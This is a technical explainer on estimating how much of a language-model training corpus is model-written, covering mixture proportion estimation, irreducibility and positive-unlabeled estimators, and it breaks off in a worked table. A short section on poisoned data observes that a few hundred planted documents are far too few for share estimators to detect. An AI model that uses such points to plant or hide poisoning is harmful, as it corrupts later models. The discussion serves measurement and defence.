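# Estimating how much of a training corpus was written by models, and what that does to alignment data

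## What exactly is being estimated?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train it on a very large collection of text, called the training corpus, and then adjust its behaviour with smaller collections that people have written or judged. Very little of this material came from language models before 2022. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a growing share has come from them, usually without a label. Estimating that share is a problem in a branch of statistics that predates chatbots and has its own vocabulary.

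### The data, and how model-written text gets in

A *pretraining corpus* is the bulk text from which a model first learns. Most of it comes from the web, often through Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has scanned public webpages since 2008 and publishes each scan, or crawl, as an open archive. FineWeb, an English corpus cleaned and deduplicated from those archives, holds more than 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). These crawls also collect model-written text, such as product descriptions that a shop owner had a chatbot write, and the archives don't record whether a person or a model wrote each page.

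*Instruction data* pairs requests with good answers, and teaches a pretrained model to respond to a user instead of continuing the text. People used to write most of the answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this stage of training, judges that models have largely taken over, because they now write better answers than most people can produce at scale. Developers add this synthetic data deliberately, so they can count it. It is harder to count answers that a developer buys as human work but a contractor drafted with a chatbot. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from online crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed model-written responses. The rate was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, so the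 less experienced may be missing some. Six of the 44 had kept such answers in their data without special treatment.

*Preference data* records which of two or more model answers an annotator judged better. For example, an annotator might read two answers, A and B, to the same question and rate them on a scale from strongly preferring A to strongly preferring B. Developers usually reduce the rating to a binary choice, train a reward model to predict such choices, and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the main techniques of alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend.

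In preference data, the answers being compared come from models by design, and it is unclear who judged them. An annotator can paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its verdict, leaving only a recorded click and no prose to examine. In a milder case, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found in an experiment with 410 annotators that people who saw a model's suggested labels moved their own labels towards the model's distribution, although a person made every final choice. Some developers openly replace the annotator with a model, and Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and model judgements behind the latest systems.

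To predict what a filter for model-written text will remove, developers need to know how much of the corpus is model-written. Suppose a detector (a classifier that scores texts for signs of model authorship) catches 90% of model-written documents and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 2% of the corpus is model-written, nearly three quarters of the documents removed will be human. If 30% is model-written, that share falls to about one in nine. Forecasters need the figure because the effect on later models depends on the amount of model-written text. *A Tale of Tails* examines how scaling laws, the regularities that link a model's performance to its size and its data, change once synthetic text enters the corpus. Lambert responds to the gloomiest forecasts that mixing in human data, together with filtering, largely prevents collapse, and this too depends on the proportions. For human feedback,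 the figure bears on whose judgement a model learns to satisfy. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, expect alignment training to avoid the problem because it mostly uses newly generated data. The crowdworker survey gives some reason to doubt that, since its respondents found undisclosed model use in newly collected human answers.

### The mixture model

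Let H be the distribution of human text, G the distribution of model-written text, and F the distribution of the corpus as a whole. Then

F = (1 − a)H + aG,

where a, a number between 0 and 1, is the share. The formula can be read as a recipe for drawing a document: toss a coin that lands on "model" with probability a, then draw from G or from H accordingly. The analyst sees the documents and never the coin. The same equation holds for the frequency of any feature of the text. If a phrase occurs in 10% of human documents and 20% of model-written ones, it will occur in 12% of a corpus whose share is one fifth.

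Statisticians use the term *mixture proportion estimation* for recovering the proportion a. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) defines it as estimating the weight of one component distribution in a mixture. The same problem arises when a company estimates what fraction of its reviews are favourable, or when an engineer looks for anomalies. Notation varies between papers. For instance, *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) writes F = (1 − ν)G + νH and uses H for the component the analyst has sampled.

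The equation assumes that each item was written entirely by a person or entirely by a model, but many real documents mix the two. Partly for this reason, *a* has no definite value until someone specifies the unit, the population, the definition of model-written text and the weighting.

### Four choices behind any share

Suppose a corpus contains 100 documents. Eighty are product descriptions written by a chatbot, each 100 tokens long, and twenty are articles written by people, each 4,000 tokens long. The chatbot wrote 80% of the documents but about 9% of the tokens (8,000 of 88,000). Both figures are correct, but a developer interested in training would probably want the token share, since models learn from tokens.

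Published estimates use different units. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) estimated that models had substantially modified 10.6% of the sentences in one machine-learning conference's peer reviews. We can't tell from that figure how many reviews contained at least one such sentence. Dolezal and colleagues report on websites but judge each page by its longest paragraph. For preference data, the natural unit is the single annotation. If a few prolific annotators cheat by using models, the share of annotations affected can be much larger than the share of annotators who cheat.

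The *population* is the set of items that count. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) count only pages with at least 500 characters of extractable main text, which leaves 58% of Common Crawl's captures since 2019. At roughly four characters to a token, that rule would remove all eighty product descriptions from the invented corpus and bring its model-written share to zero. The age of the pages matters at least as much. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from a July 2026 crawl, and on 35% of the pages in that crawl with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. The detector was the same for both figures, but most of the web is old. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, according to Pew, so the higher figure may not hold for new pages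 in general.

The share of a corpus that is model-written can range from almost none to almost all, depending on what counts as model-written. In *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, Liang (2026) used a language model to proofread, restructure or fully generate scientific abstracts, then estimated the model-written share in each case with the same method. Proofreading raised the estimate by about one percentage point above its baseline error. Restructuring raised it to around 50%, and full generation to as much as 97%. Under the widest definition, the true share was 100% in all three cases, because a model had worked on every abstract.

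The choice of detector can unintentionally determine what counts as model-written. Visokay and colleagues ran two detectors on 258 texts that people had written together with language models, which contributed a median of 77% of the tokens. One detector flagged 94% of the texts and the other 34%. The two had performed almost equally well on fully generated English text, so the gap comes from how each classifies jointly written text.

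One can also ask who had the ideas. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IDEALENS*, trained a detector on paraphrased outlines of documents, so that it had to rely on content rather than the original wording. When models wrote documents from full human outlines, a commercial prose detector flagged 92% of them and the idea detector flagged 7%. People also wrote fifty stories from scratch, following outlines of model-generated stories. The prose detector flagged 8% of these and the idea detector flagged 68%. Someone worried about a narrowing of style in training data needs the prose figure, while someone who wants to know whether an annotator's written reasons are the annotator's own would care more about the idea figure.

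*Weighting* decides how much each item counts. The simplest choice counts every page equally, but readers visit some pages more than others, and developers also train more on some sources. Visokay and colleagues sort web domains by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to a domain. The least connected tier holds 38.0% of eligible pages and 21.3% of the link weight. The most connected tier, a few hundred domains, holds 4.2% of the pages and 30.2% of the weight. In August 2026 the estimated model-written shares in these two tiers were 27.5% and 11.6%. Combining just these two tiers gives a share of about 26% if every page counts equally and about 18% if pages count by link weight. (The weights are averages over crawls since 2019, so this is an illustration and not an estimate for the web.) A developer who repeats encyclopedias and drops low-quality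 pages applies another weighting, so the share in the training run can differ greatly from the share in the crawl.

### Poisoned and leaked material

Two other unwanted components are much smaller. *Poisoned data* consists of examples that someone plants to change a model's behaviour. *Test leakage* is the presence in the training data of items, word for word or paraphrased, from tests that will later be used to measure the model. Suppose an attacker plants 500 documents of 1,000 tokens each in a corpus the size of FineWeb. Those documents would make up about three parts in a hundred million of the corpus. Ten copies of a 1,000-question test, at 200 tokens a question, would make up about one part in ten million. Both shares are far too small to detect with an estimator accurate to one percentage point, which would be very good accuracy for model-written text.

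Even a small amount of planted or leaked text can do harm, because an attacker picks planted text for its effect and a leaked answer inflates the score on its test. Leakage is often more usefully measured as the fraction of a test's questions that occur in the corpus than as a share of the corpus. The components also overlap, since an attacker can have a model write the planted documents, so their shares can't simply be added.

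### What the analyst has to work with

The available methods depend on which *reference samples* exist, meaning samples known to come from one component only.

With samples of human-written and model-written text, an analyst can compare the corpus with each. Liang and colleagues used peer reviews from before ChatGPT as their human sample, and generated the model sample by giving a language model the papers and the reviewers' instructions. The model sample is less reliable because the analyst chooses the model and prompt, and the people who wrote the corpus may have used different ones.

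Often the only trustworthy sample is of human-written text. For the web, this sample is easy to get because anyone can download crawls from before 2022. Visokay and colleagues treat 30 such crawls as practically free of model-written text. Nobody has a comparable sample of all the text chatbots have put online since then.

The opposite case arises when a type of text is recent. If a company opened an annotation task in 2025, no answers predate chatbots, so the analyst cannot confirm that any answer was written by a human, though they can generate as many model answers as they need.

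Estimating from a sample of one component and an unlabelled mixture is called the *positive-unlabeled setting*, where "positive" means the component we have a sample of. The mathematics is the same whether that sample is human or model-written, but a human sample gives an estimate of 1 − a and a model-written sample gives an estimate of a.

### Measuring a share without labelling each text

An analyst can estimate the model-written share of a corpus without classifying any particular document. Suppose again that a phrase occurs in 10% of human documents and 20% of model-written ones, and that the analyst finds it in 12% of a corpus of 100,000 documents. Solving the mixture equation gives a share of 20%, with a standard error of about one percentage point. A document that contains the phrase still has only a one in three chance of being model-written, so the phrase would be useless as evidence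 against an individual author, even though it gives a quite precise estimate of the share. On test corpora with a known share, the corpus-level method of Liang and colleagues, which classifies no individual texts, had an error 3.4 times smaller than the text-by-text detectors they compared it with.

An analyst who classifies each text can misclassify some and still estimate the share correctly, because errors in opposite directions can cancel, as *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) observes, but they do so only by luck. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) gives the example of 1,000 rooftops, 100 of them with solar panels, and a classifier that recognises 98% of the panels and wrongly reports them on 3% of the bare roofs. It counts 98 + 27 = 125. If 600 roofs had panels, the same classifier would count 588 + 12 = 600, the correct number. The size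 of the error therefore depends on the very quantity being estimated. This is why, as *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021) recounts, estimating shares became a separate task, called quantification, with its own methods and measures of success.

Better methods assume that the proportions of the classes may change between the reference data and the target, but that each class looks the same in both. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) states this assumption explicitly. It is doubtful for text, because people pick up new phrases and new models write differently from old ones. If human writers in the example had come to use the phrase in 11% of their documents, the true model-written share would also be 11%, but the analyst with the old reference sample would still report 20%. The problem is worse when there is a sample of only one class. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*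 (2021) notes that without further assumptions, such as irreducibility, even unlimited data cannot determine the share.

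## When do the data determine the share at all?

A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data would narrow it down to a single value. An example corpus with three types of document shows why the model-written share isn't identifiable from one reference sample and an unlabelled corpus, and what further assumptions or evidence would help.

### Three types of document

Suppose every document is a forum post, a news story or a product description. People mostly write forum posts, models mostly write product descriptions, and models wrote 30% of the corpus.

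| | Forum posts | News stories | Product descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text (H) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Model-written text (G) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Corpus (F) | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| F divided by H | 0.75 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| F divided by G | 4.50 | 1.00 | 0.417 |

The corpus row follows from the mixture equation. For forum posts, 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.45.

An analyst who knows H and F exactly but has never seen G could wrongly guess that models wrote half the corpus and that their output is 30% forum posts, 30% news stories and 40% product descriptions. Half of H plus half of (0.30, 0.30, 0.40) reproduces the corpus's mix of text exactly, even though the guess counts some human text, equal to 20% of the corpus, as model-written.

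The same move works for any corpus. Let a be the true model-written share and δ any number from 0 to 1 − a. Then

F = (1 − a)H + aG

= (1 − a − δ)H + (δH + aG)

= (1 − a − δ)H + (a + δ)G′, where G′ = (δH + aG)/(a + δ).

G′ is a weighted average of two distributions, so it is also a distribution, and the analyst has no sample of model-written text that could rule it out. The share a + δ therefore fits the data exactly as well as a does. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) made this argument in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* for an engineer who has examples of normal items and an unlabelled batch that may contain abnormal ones. They noted that the engineer can't even rule out that the whole batch is abnormal. For text, this would mean that models wrote the entire corpus and that the distribution of their writing is the same as that of the corpus.

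In the other direction there is a limit. If people wrote a fraction k of the corpus, their forum posts alone make up 0.60k of it. Forum posts are only 45% of the corpus, so k can't exceed 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. News stories and product descriptions give weaker limits. In general, the largest possible weight of H in F is the smallest value of the ratio F/H:

κ(F|H) = inf F(S)/H(S),

where S ranges over all sets of documents that people sometimes write. (The infimum, "inf", is the lowest value that the ratio reaches or approaches.) With the human reference alone, then, the human share could be anything up to 0.75 and the model-written share anything from 0.25 to 1.

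An analyst who has a sample of model-written text but no human sample can only put an upper limit on the model-written share. The ratio F/G is smallest for product descriptions, at 0.25/0.60, so the share is at most about 0.417 and could be zero.

With both references, the share is the only unknown left. The forum posts give 0.60(1 − a) + 0.10a = 0.45, so a = 0.30, and the product descriptions give the same answer. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* proves that two reference samples identify the share whenever the two components differ at all. Its formula divides the lower bound from the human reference by a correction for the overlap between the components:

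a = (1 − κ(F|H)) / (1 − κ(G|H)) = (1 − 0.75)/(1 − 1/6) = 0.30.

### Irreducibility and stronger conditions

Many shares fit the data, so an analyst with one reference sample needs a reason to prefer one. Blanchard, Lee and Scott choose the smallest share of the unknown component, G, that can explain the difference between the two samples. This is the true share if G contains no portion of the reference component, H, meaning that no distribution Q and γ above zero satisfy G = γH + (1 − γ)Q. They call such a G a "proper novelty distribution", and later papers call it *irreducible* with respect to H.

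Irreducibility does not hold in the invented corpus, because models write some forum posts and their output can be split into one sixth H and five sixths (0, 0.30, 0.70). An analyst who assumes irreducibility will report a share of 25%, when the true share is 30%.

If the irreducibility assumption were wrong, the data would not reveal it. Whenever F and H differ, exactly one share makes the unknown component irreducible, and that share fits the data perfectly. *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) points out that checking the assumption would take a sample of the unknown component, which the analyst lacks.

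Two stronger conditions are easier to picture. An *anchor set* is a region where the reference component has positive probability and the unknown component has none, such as a kind of document that people write and models never do. Full separability means that the two components don't overlap anywhere, so a good enough classifier could label every document and the analyst would only have to count the labels. According to the survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), separability implies an anchor set, and an anchor set implies irreducibility.

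Irreducibility is only slightly weaker than having an anchor set, but the difference affects the speed of estimation. Irreducibility requires the ratio G/H to get arbitrarily close to zero, while an anchor set requires it to equal zero somewhere. Take two bell curves of equal width with different centres. Far out on one side, the ratio approaches zero but never reaches it, so irreducibility holds without an anchor set. If the unknown component has the wider curve, the ratio stays above some positive number and irreducibility fails. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) use examples of this kind in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, and add that the violation shrinks very fast as the two centres move apart.

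Papers differ in their terminology. *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari, 2016) uses "separability" for a softened version of the anchor-set condition. This version replaces the region with a function that takes low values on the unknown component and higher values on the reference. Classes that are separable in this sense can overlap.

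### What irreducibility means for text

When irreducibility fails, the size of the error is simple to state. Write β for κ(G|H), the largest portion of human text that one could find inside model-written text. Yao and colleagues show that estimators built on irreducibility converge to a reference share that is too large by β times the unknown share. For a human reference, this means the estimated model-written share converges to

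a(1 − β).

The result is a lower bound on the true share. With β = 1/6, a true share of 30% gives an estimate of 25%. If models imitated people perfectly, β would be 1 and the estimate would be zero whatever the true share.

Pretraining moves models in that direction because it penalizes them most for giving almost no probability to text that people wrote. A model trained this way should put some weight on most of what people write. This makes trends in the share hard to read. Suppose the true model-written share of a web crawl rises from 25% to 40% over two years while better models raise β from 0.2 to 0.5. The lower bound is 20% at both the start and the end, so a chart of it would show no growth.

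However, β depends on the kind of document that models produce least often relative to people, not on how similar the two are on average. Chatbots may write excellent news stories but almost never write a misspelt complaint about a neighbour's dog. One such kind of document can keep β close to zero. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, consider the anchor-set condition approximately true in most practical cases, but Yao and colleagues think that even irreducibility may fail in many real applications.

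For text, an approximate anchor set may be good enough if models wrote a large share of the corpus. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* shows that the estimated human share equals the true human share divided by the human fraction in the purest region of the corpus. If that region is 99% human and models wrote 30% of the whole, the estimated model share is 29.3%. If models wrote 2%, the estimate is about 1%, half the true value.

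The bound also depends on the choice of features. A model would practically never produce the exact sequence of words in almost any long human document. But nobody can estimate the frequency of a document that occurs once, so analysts reduce documents to features such as word frequencies or a detector's score, and the condition has to hold for those features. Coarser features can only loosen the bound. If the analyst in the example can't tell forum posts from news stories, the combined type makes up 90% of human text and 75% of the corpus. The limit on the human share rises to 0.75/0.90, and the lower bound on the model-written share falls from 25% to about 17%. Finer features can tighten the bound. Suppose a third of human forum posts belong to a genre that models never write. These posts are 20% of human text and 14% of the corpus, so the limit on the human share is 0.14/0.20, or 70%, and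 the lower bound on the model-written share equals the correct value of 30%.

If the reference is model-written, irreducibility requires some kind of model output that people practically never write. This condition seems harder to meet, at least for ordinary prose, because people collectively write in such varied ways. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* describes a similar case in radiation detection, where a source of interest emits gamma rays in a narrow range of energies and the background covers that range and more. An estimator then attributes some of the background to the source. An analyst who knows only what chatbot answers look like will likewise count some human answers as model-written.

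### How much data it takes

Even when irreducibility holds, there may be no useful guarantee for a sample of realistic size. Blanchard, Lee and Scott constructed an estimator that converges to the right value for every pair of distributions satisfying the condition, but they also proved that no estimator converges at a guaranteed speed. For any estimator and any fixed sample size, some pair of distributions leaves the average error above a constant that doesn't shrink as the samples grow.

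Identifying the share can depend on very rare documents. Suppose models produce every common kind of document at least half as often as people do, but never produce one rare kind that makes up one in a million human documents. That kind is an anchor set, so unlimited data would identify the share. But a reference sample of 100,000 documents will probably contain none of it, and the analyst will report a model-written share that may be only half the true one. The sample would need 100 million documents to include about a hundred of the rare kind.

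The same paper derives lower confidence limits on the unknown share that need no assumption about the distributions. It also proves that even assuming irreducibility does not give a useful upper limit, except when there is a finite list of document types, as in the invented corpus. So an analyst with a human reference can establish a minimum share of model-written text, but has to assume more about how models write to establish a maximum.

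Scott (2015), in *A Rate of Convergence for Mixture Proportion Estimation*, obtained a guaranteed speed from a stronger assumption. In the version that Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues give, the reference component must reach somewhere that the unknown component doesn't, which is essentially the anchor-set condition. For large enough samples the error is then, with high probability, at most

C(√(log m / m) + √(log n / n)),

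where m and n are the sizes of the two samples. Going from 10,000 to a million documents in each cuts this limit by a factor of about eight. The constant C depends on the distributions, however, and when the anchor set is as rare as one document in a million it will be enormous. Ramaswamy and colleagues prove a slightly faster rate, without the logarithm, under their own separability condition. If that condition holds only approximately, their estimate settles at a fixed distance from the truth and more data doesn't bring it closer.

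### Regrouping

Two groups of researchers have tried to estimate shares where irreducibility fails. Yao and colleagues change the problem so that an anchor set exists. They choose a region that contains little of the unknown component and count that part as reference too. In the invented corpus, this means counting all forum posts as human. Model-written forum posts make up 3% of the corpus, so the model-written share falls from 30% to 27% in the new problem, where irreducibility holds by construction. The answer of 27% is still wrong, but it is closer to the true share than the earlier answer of 25%.

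Doing this exactly would require knowing which forum posts models wrote. In practice, Yao and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish the reference sample from the mixture. They then copy the 10% of the mixture that looks most like the reference into the reference sample and run an ordinary estimator. They chose 10% after trying a range of values on synthetic data.

If the two samples are of equal size, this procedure gives a share of 29.3% for the invented corpus, which is close to the true share. Copying 20% instead of 10% would give 32.5%. More seriously, the same H and F would arise if models wrote 25% of the corpus, with output (0, 0.30, 0.70) and therefore no forum posts. The procedure would still return 29.3%, so the adjustment would have made a correct estimate wrong. Any method that uses only the two samples has this problem, because it must return the same number in both cases.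 *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* proves more generally, for an idealised form of the practical procedure, that regrouping underestimates the share of the reference component when irreducibility holds.

Yao and colleagues tested regrouping with five estimators on nine standard machine-learning datasets, using samples of 800 to 3,200 items. The average absolute error fell for all five. The most accurate estimator's error fell from 0.116 to 0.100, which is still ten percentage points. But on one dataset, shuttle, regrouping made three of the five estimators worse at every sample size. One would expect such mixed results if irreducibility holds for some datasets and not for others.

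### Adding outside knowledge

*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* instead uses information that the two samples don't contain. The only extra information needed is the highest probability, s, that an item in one region of the data belongs to the reference component. The reference share is then s times the smallest value of F/H in that region. Irreducibility is the special case in which the region covers everything the reference component can produce and s equals 1.

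In the invented corpus, people wrote 42 of every 45 forum posts. If the analyst could establish this, perhaps from a forum's editing logs, they could calculate the human share as 42/45 × 0.75 = 0.70. They wouldn't need a sample of model-written text, or to know who wrote the news stories and product descriptions.

The paper turns this into a procedure that works with any existing estimator:

1. Keep each item of the mixture with a probability equal to the known limit on its chance of belonging to the reference component, and keep it for certain where no limit is known.
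2. Run the estimator on what remains.
3. Multiply the result by the fraction of items kept.

For the invented corpus, the analyst discards one forum post in fifteen at random, which leaves 97% of the documents. The ordinary estimate of the human share in the thinned corpus is 0.722, which is 0.722 × 0.97 = 0.70 of the full corpus. On average, this removes as much text as models contributed to the forum posts, so the thinned corpus can be treated as if models had written none of its forum posts.

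Even a loose upper limit on the human-written share of the forum posts can improve the estimate. An analyst who knows only that people wrote at most 97% of the posts gets a model-written share of about 27%, which is closer to the true 30% than the uncorrected 25% is. With unlimited data, applying a valid limit never increases the error. But if the analyst wrongly believes that people wrote only 80% of the forum posts, the estimate rises to 40%.

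The experiments tested four estimators in ten settings, with true shares from 10% to 75%. They used simulated gamma-ray measurements, synthetic data and four standard datasets that the researchers altered so that irreducibility failed. Without correction, the estimators overestimated the reference share on average in 37 of the 40 combinations, as the theory predicts. The procedure reduced the average error in 38 of the 40. On the gamma-ray data, it cut one estimator's error from 0.163 to 0.042. Regrouping did less well, and it increased one estimator's error in eight of the ten settings.

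The researchers had suitable outside knowledge in these tests, in several cases because they had built the data to provide it. They acknowledge that each application may need its own way of obtaining the limit. For web text, this would probably mean sampling one particular kind of document and finding out whether a person or a model wrote each one. That is laborious, but much less so than assembling a representative sample of everything models have written.

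### When both reference samples are impure

Either reference sample may be mixed, although we have treated both as pure so far. A human reference collected in 2023 may already contain model-written text, and a collection of posts labelled as AI-generated may include some that people wrote or largely rewrote. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues studied this situation, which they call a contamination model, as part of the theory of learning from wrongly labelled examples (label noise). Their example was a detector that registers both neutrons and gamma rays. The events that produce neutrons also produce gamma rays, and background radiation adds more of both, so a pure sample of either is very hard to collect.

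Let models have written a fraction p of the human reference, and people a fraction q of the model reference. With p = 10% and q = 20%, the two references in the invented example become (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) and (0.20, 0.30, 0.50). An analyst who treats them as pure will calculate a share of 28.6%. The forum posts and the product descriptions agree on this figure, so the fit gives no warning. Someone who knew p and q could correct it:

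true share = p + (1 − p − q) × calculated share = 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.286 = 0.30.

If p and q are unknown, Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues need two conditions to identify them. First, p + q must be less than 1, since otherwise swapping the names "human" and "model-written" could fit the data equally well. Second, the pure components must be *mutually irreducible*, meaning that neither contains a portion of the other. Together these conditions determine unique values of p and q, which one can calculate from the largest weight of each impure sample in the other.

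The second condition, mutual irreducibility, fails for the invented corpus, and the method overestimates the contamination. It gives p = 21% and q = 29%, and reconstructs a human component with no product descriptions and a model component with no forum posts. From these results, the analyst would put the model-written share at 35.7%. Every pair of distinct samples has exactly one solution that meets both conditions, so again the data can't show that the assumption is false. The paper shows that this solution has the most total contamination and the greatest distance between the two components. An analyst who keeps only the first condition can conclude only that the share lies between 18% and 50%.

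*Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016) covers the case of one impure reference sample and an unlabelled mixture. The structure is the same, because both samples are again mixtures of the same two components, and the paper again chooses the solution that makes the components as different as possible. Preference data with some labels reversed also has this structure.

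Web crawls from before 2022 help because they fix p at practically zero. In the invented example, using a pure human reference with the same impure model reference narrows the range of possible shares from 18–50% to 25–37.5%.

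## How do positive-unlabeled estimators compute a share?

Given a human reference and irreducibility, we can estimate the human share by finding the smallest value of F/H. This is easy when a corpus has three kinds of document with known frequencies. Real corpora have too many kinds of document to tabulate, and in a finite sample a ratio can be small by chance. Positive-unlabeled estimators differ mainly in how they search for the minimum and how they guard against ratios that are small by chance.

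### Rescaling a classifier's scores

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, turned the problem into ordinary classification. They wanted to find proteins missing from TCDB, a specialised database of proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes. They had TCDB's records and a much larger general database, but no list of proteins that didn't belong in TCDB.

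For text, put the reference sample and the corpus into one pool. Let y = 1 if a person wrote document x, and s = 1 if the document carries the label "human" because it came from the reference sample. Elkan and Noto assume that the labelled documents are "selected completely at random" from the human ones. Every human document in the pool then has the same chance c of carrying a label, whatever it contains, and model-written documents never carry one. It follows that

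P(s = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 | x) × P(s = 1 | x, y = 1) = c × P(y = 1 | x).

Any standard classifier can learn the probability that a document is labelled, because it only has to tell labelled documents from unlabelled ones. Dividing its score by c, the fraction of human documents that are labelled, gives the probability that a person wrote the document. The same constant gives the human share of the pool, since a pool with n labelled documents must contain n/c human ones.

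To estimate c, Elkan and Noto average the classifier's scores over labelled documents that they kept out of training. Suppose the pool has 10,000 reference documents and 10,000 corpus documents, and people wrote 7,000 of the corpus documents. Then c is 10,000/17,000, or 0.588. An analyst who finds an average score of 0.588 can divide 10,000 by it to get about 17,000 human documents in the pool, then subtract the 10,000 reference documents to get about 7,000 in the corpus.

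The average equals c only if every labelled document is of a kind that models never write. Elkan and Noto's proof assumes this by setting P(y = 1 | x) to 1 for labelled documents, which is wrong if the two classes overlap. In the invented corpus of forum posts, news stories and product descriptions, an ideal classifier would score the three types 0.571, 0.500 and 0.286. Its average score over human text is 0.521, which implies a model-written share of 8% when the true share is 30%. Elkan and Noto also mention using the highest score instead of the average, which gives 0.571 and a share of 25%, the same lower bound as the ratio F/H. They prefer the average because the maximum depends on a single document and is much noisier.

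The average worked very well in their own test. They had 2,453 TCDB records and 4,906 others, 348 of which an earlier manual check had found to belong in TCDB. Their estimates of c came within 0.15% of the correct value, 0.876, and an error of that size changes the implied number of missing records by about four. But the conditions were favourable because the classes hardly overlapped, as shown by a classifier with all the true labels getting 96% of the records right.

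Elkan and Noto also warn that the share is not identifiable if the labelled and unlabelled samples come from separate collections, as they nearly always do for web text. An anchor set makes the share identifiable, but the random-labelling assumption then becomes more demanding, because the labelled sample has to look like a random draw from the human part of the particular corpus being measured.

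### Subtracting until the remainder is impossible

Ramaswamy and colleagues consider it roundabout to estimate a probability for every item when the goal is a single number, so their method tests candidate shares instead. For each candidate human share k, it subtracts that much human text from the corpus and rescales the remainder to (F − kH)/(1 − k). In the invented corpus, a candidate of 60% leaves 22.5% forum posts, 30% news stories and 47.5% product descriptions, a mix that models could have written. A candidate of 80% leaves −15% forum posts, which is impossible. The largest candidate that leaves a possible mix is 75%.

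For real documents, the method needs a measure of how far a remainder is from being possible. Ramaswamy and colleagues use a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two items, and represent each sample by the average of the kernel over its items. One can add and subtract these averages like the distributions themselves. For each candidate share, a standard optimisation routine finds the mixture of sampled items, with nonnegative weights, that is closest to the remainder. With unlimited data and suitable separation between the classes, the distance between the two stays at zero up to the true share and then rises.

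In finite samples the distance starts to rise early, so the analyst must decide how large a distance, or how steep a rise, counts as a departure from zero. The theory gives a suitable range for the steepness, but that range depends on the true share and on how well the classes separate, neither of which the analyst knows.

### Reducing each document to one score

A third approach uses a classifier only to rank documents. It trains the classifier to tell the reference sample from the corpus, scores both samples, and compares the two sets of scores. The mixture equation holds for scores as it does for documents, and one score per document is much easier to work with than the full text.

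AlphaMax and DEDPUL both work this way. DEDPUL estimates the density of each sample's scores, then alternates between updating the share and updating each item's probability of belonging to the reference class. TIcE finds a region that belongs to the reference class by growing a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data on single features, and doesn't need scores. In *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021), Garg, Wu and colleagues report that DEDPUL's author acknowledges it often fails and returns zero, so the analyst has to use another estimator.

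The papers behind AlphaMax and DEDPUL justify the reduction by assuming that the classifier orders items as an ideal one would. Garg and colleagues show that this assumption can fail even in a simple case. They spread one class evenly over a triangle above a horizontal line and the other over a triangle below it. A horizontal boundary separates the classes perfectly, but a linear classifier trained to distinguish the upper class from a half-and-half mixture of the two learns a tilted boundary, so it orders some points incorrectly. It still gives its highest scores only to points from the upper class, which is enough to estimate the share.

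### Best Bin Estimation

Garg and colleagues built their estimator, Best Bin Estimation, on that observation. Write H(c), G(c) and F(c) for the fractions of human text, model-written text and the corpus that score at least c, where high scores mean "like the human reference". These documents form the *top bin*. The mixture equation gives

F(c)/H(c) = (1 − a) + a × G(c)/H(c).

The ratio can't fall below the human share, 1 − a, and equals it when no model-written document scores above c. The classifier's scores needn't be accurate probabilities, and it can rank documents below the threshold badly, as long as almost all documents above the threshold are human-written. If a few model-written documents score above c, the ratio exceeds the human share by a × G(c)/H(c).

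One might simply take the smallest ratio over all thresholds. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) summarises the method in this form. Garg and colleagues found that the raw minimum gives poor estimates, because very high thresholds leave only a few documents and some of their ratios are small by luck. They therefore add an allowance for chance to each ratio and choose the threshold with the lowest total:

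F(c)/H(c) + (1 + γ)/H(c) × (√(ln(4/δ)/2m) + √(ln(4/δ)/2n)).

Here m and n are the sizes of the corpus sample and the reference sample, neither of which was used to train the classifier. The number δ is the accepted probability that sampling error exceeds the allowance at some threshold, and γ is a small constant, 0.01 in the paper's experiments. The estimate is the ratio at the chosen threshold, without the allowance.

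Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that we have 10,000 reference pages and 10,000 corpus pages, that people wrote 70% of the corpus, and that δ is 0.1.

| Score at least | Reference pages | Corpus pages | Ratio | Allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.027 | 1.027 |
| 0.50 | 6,000 | 4,500 | 0.750 | 0.046 | 0.796 |
| 0.70 | 4,000 | 2,860 | 0.715 | 0.069 | 0.784 |
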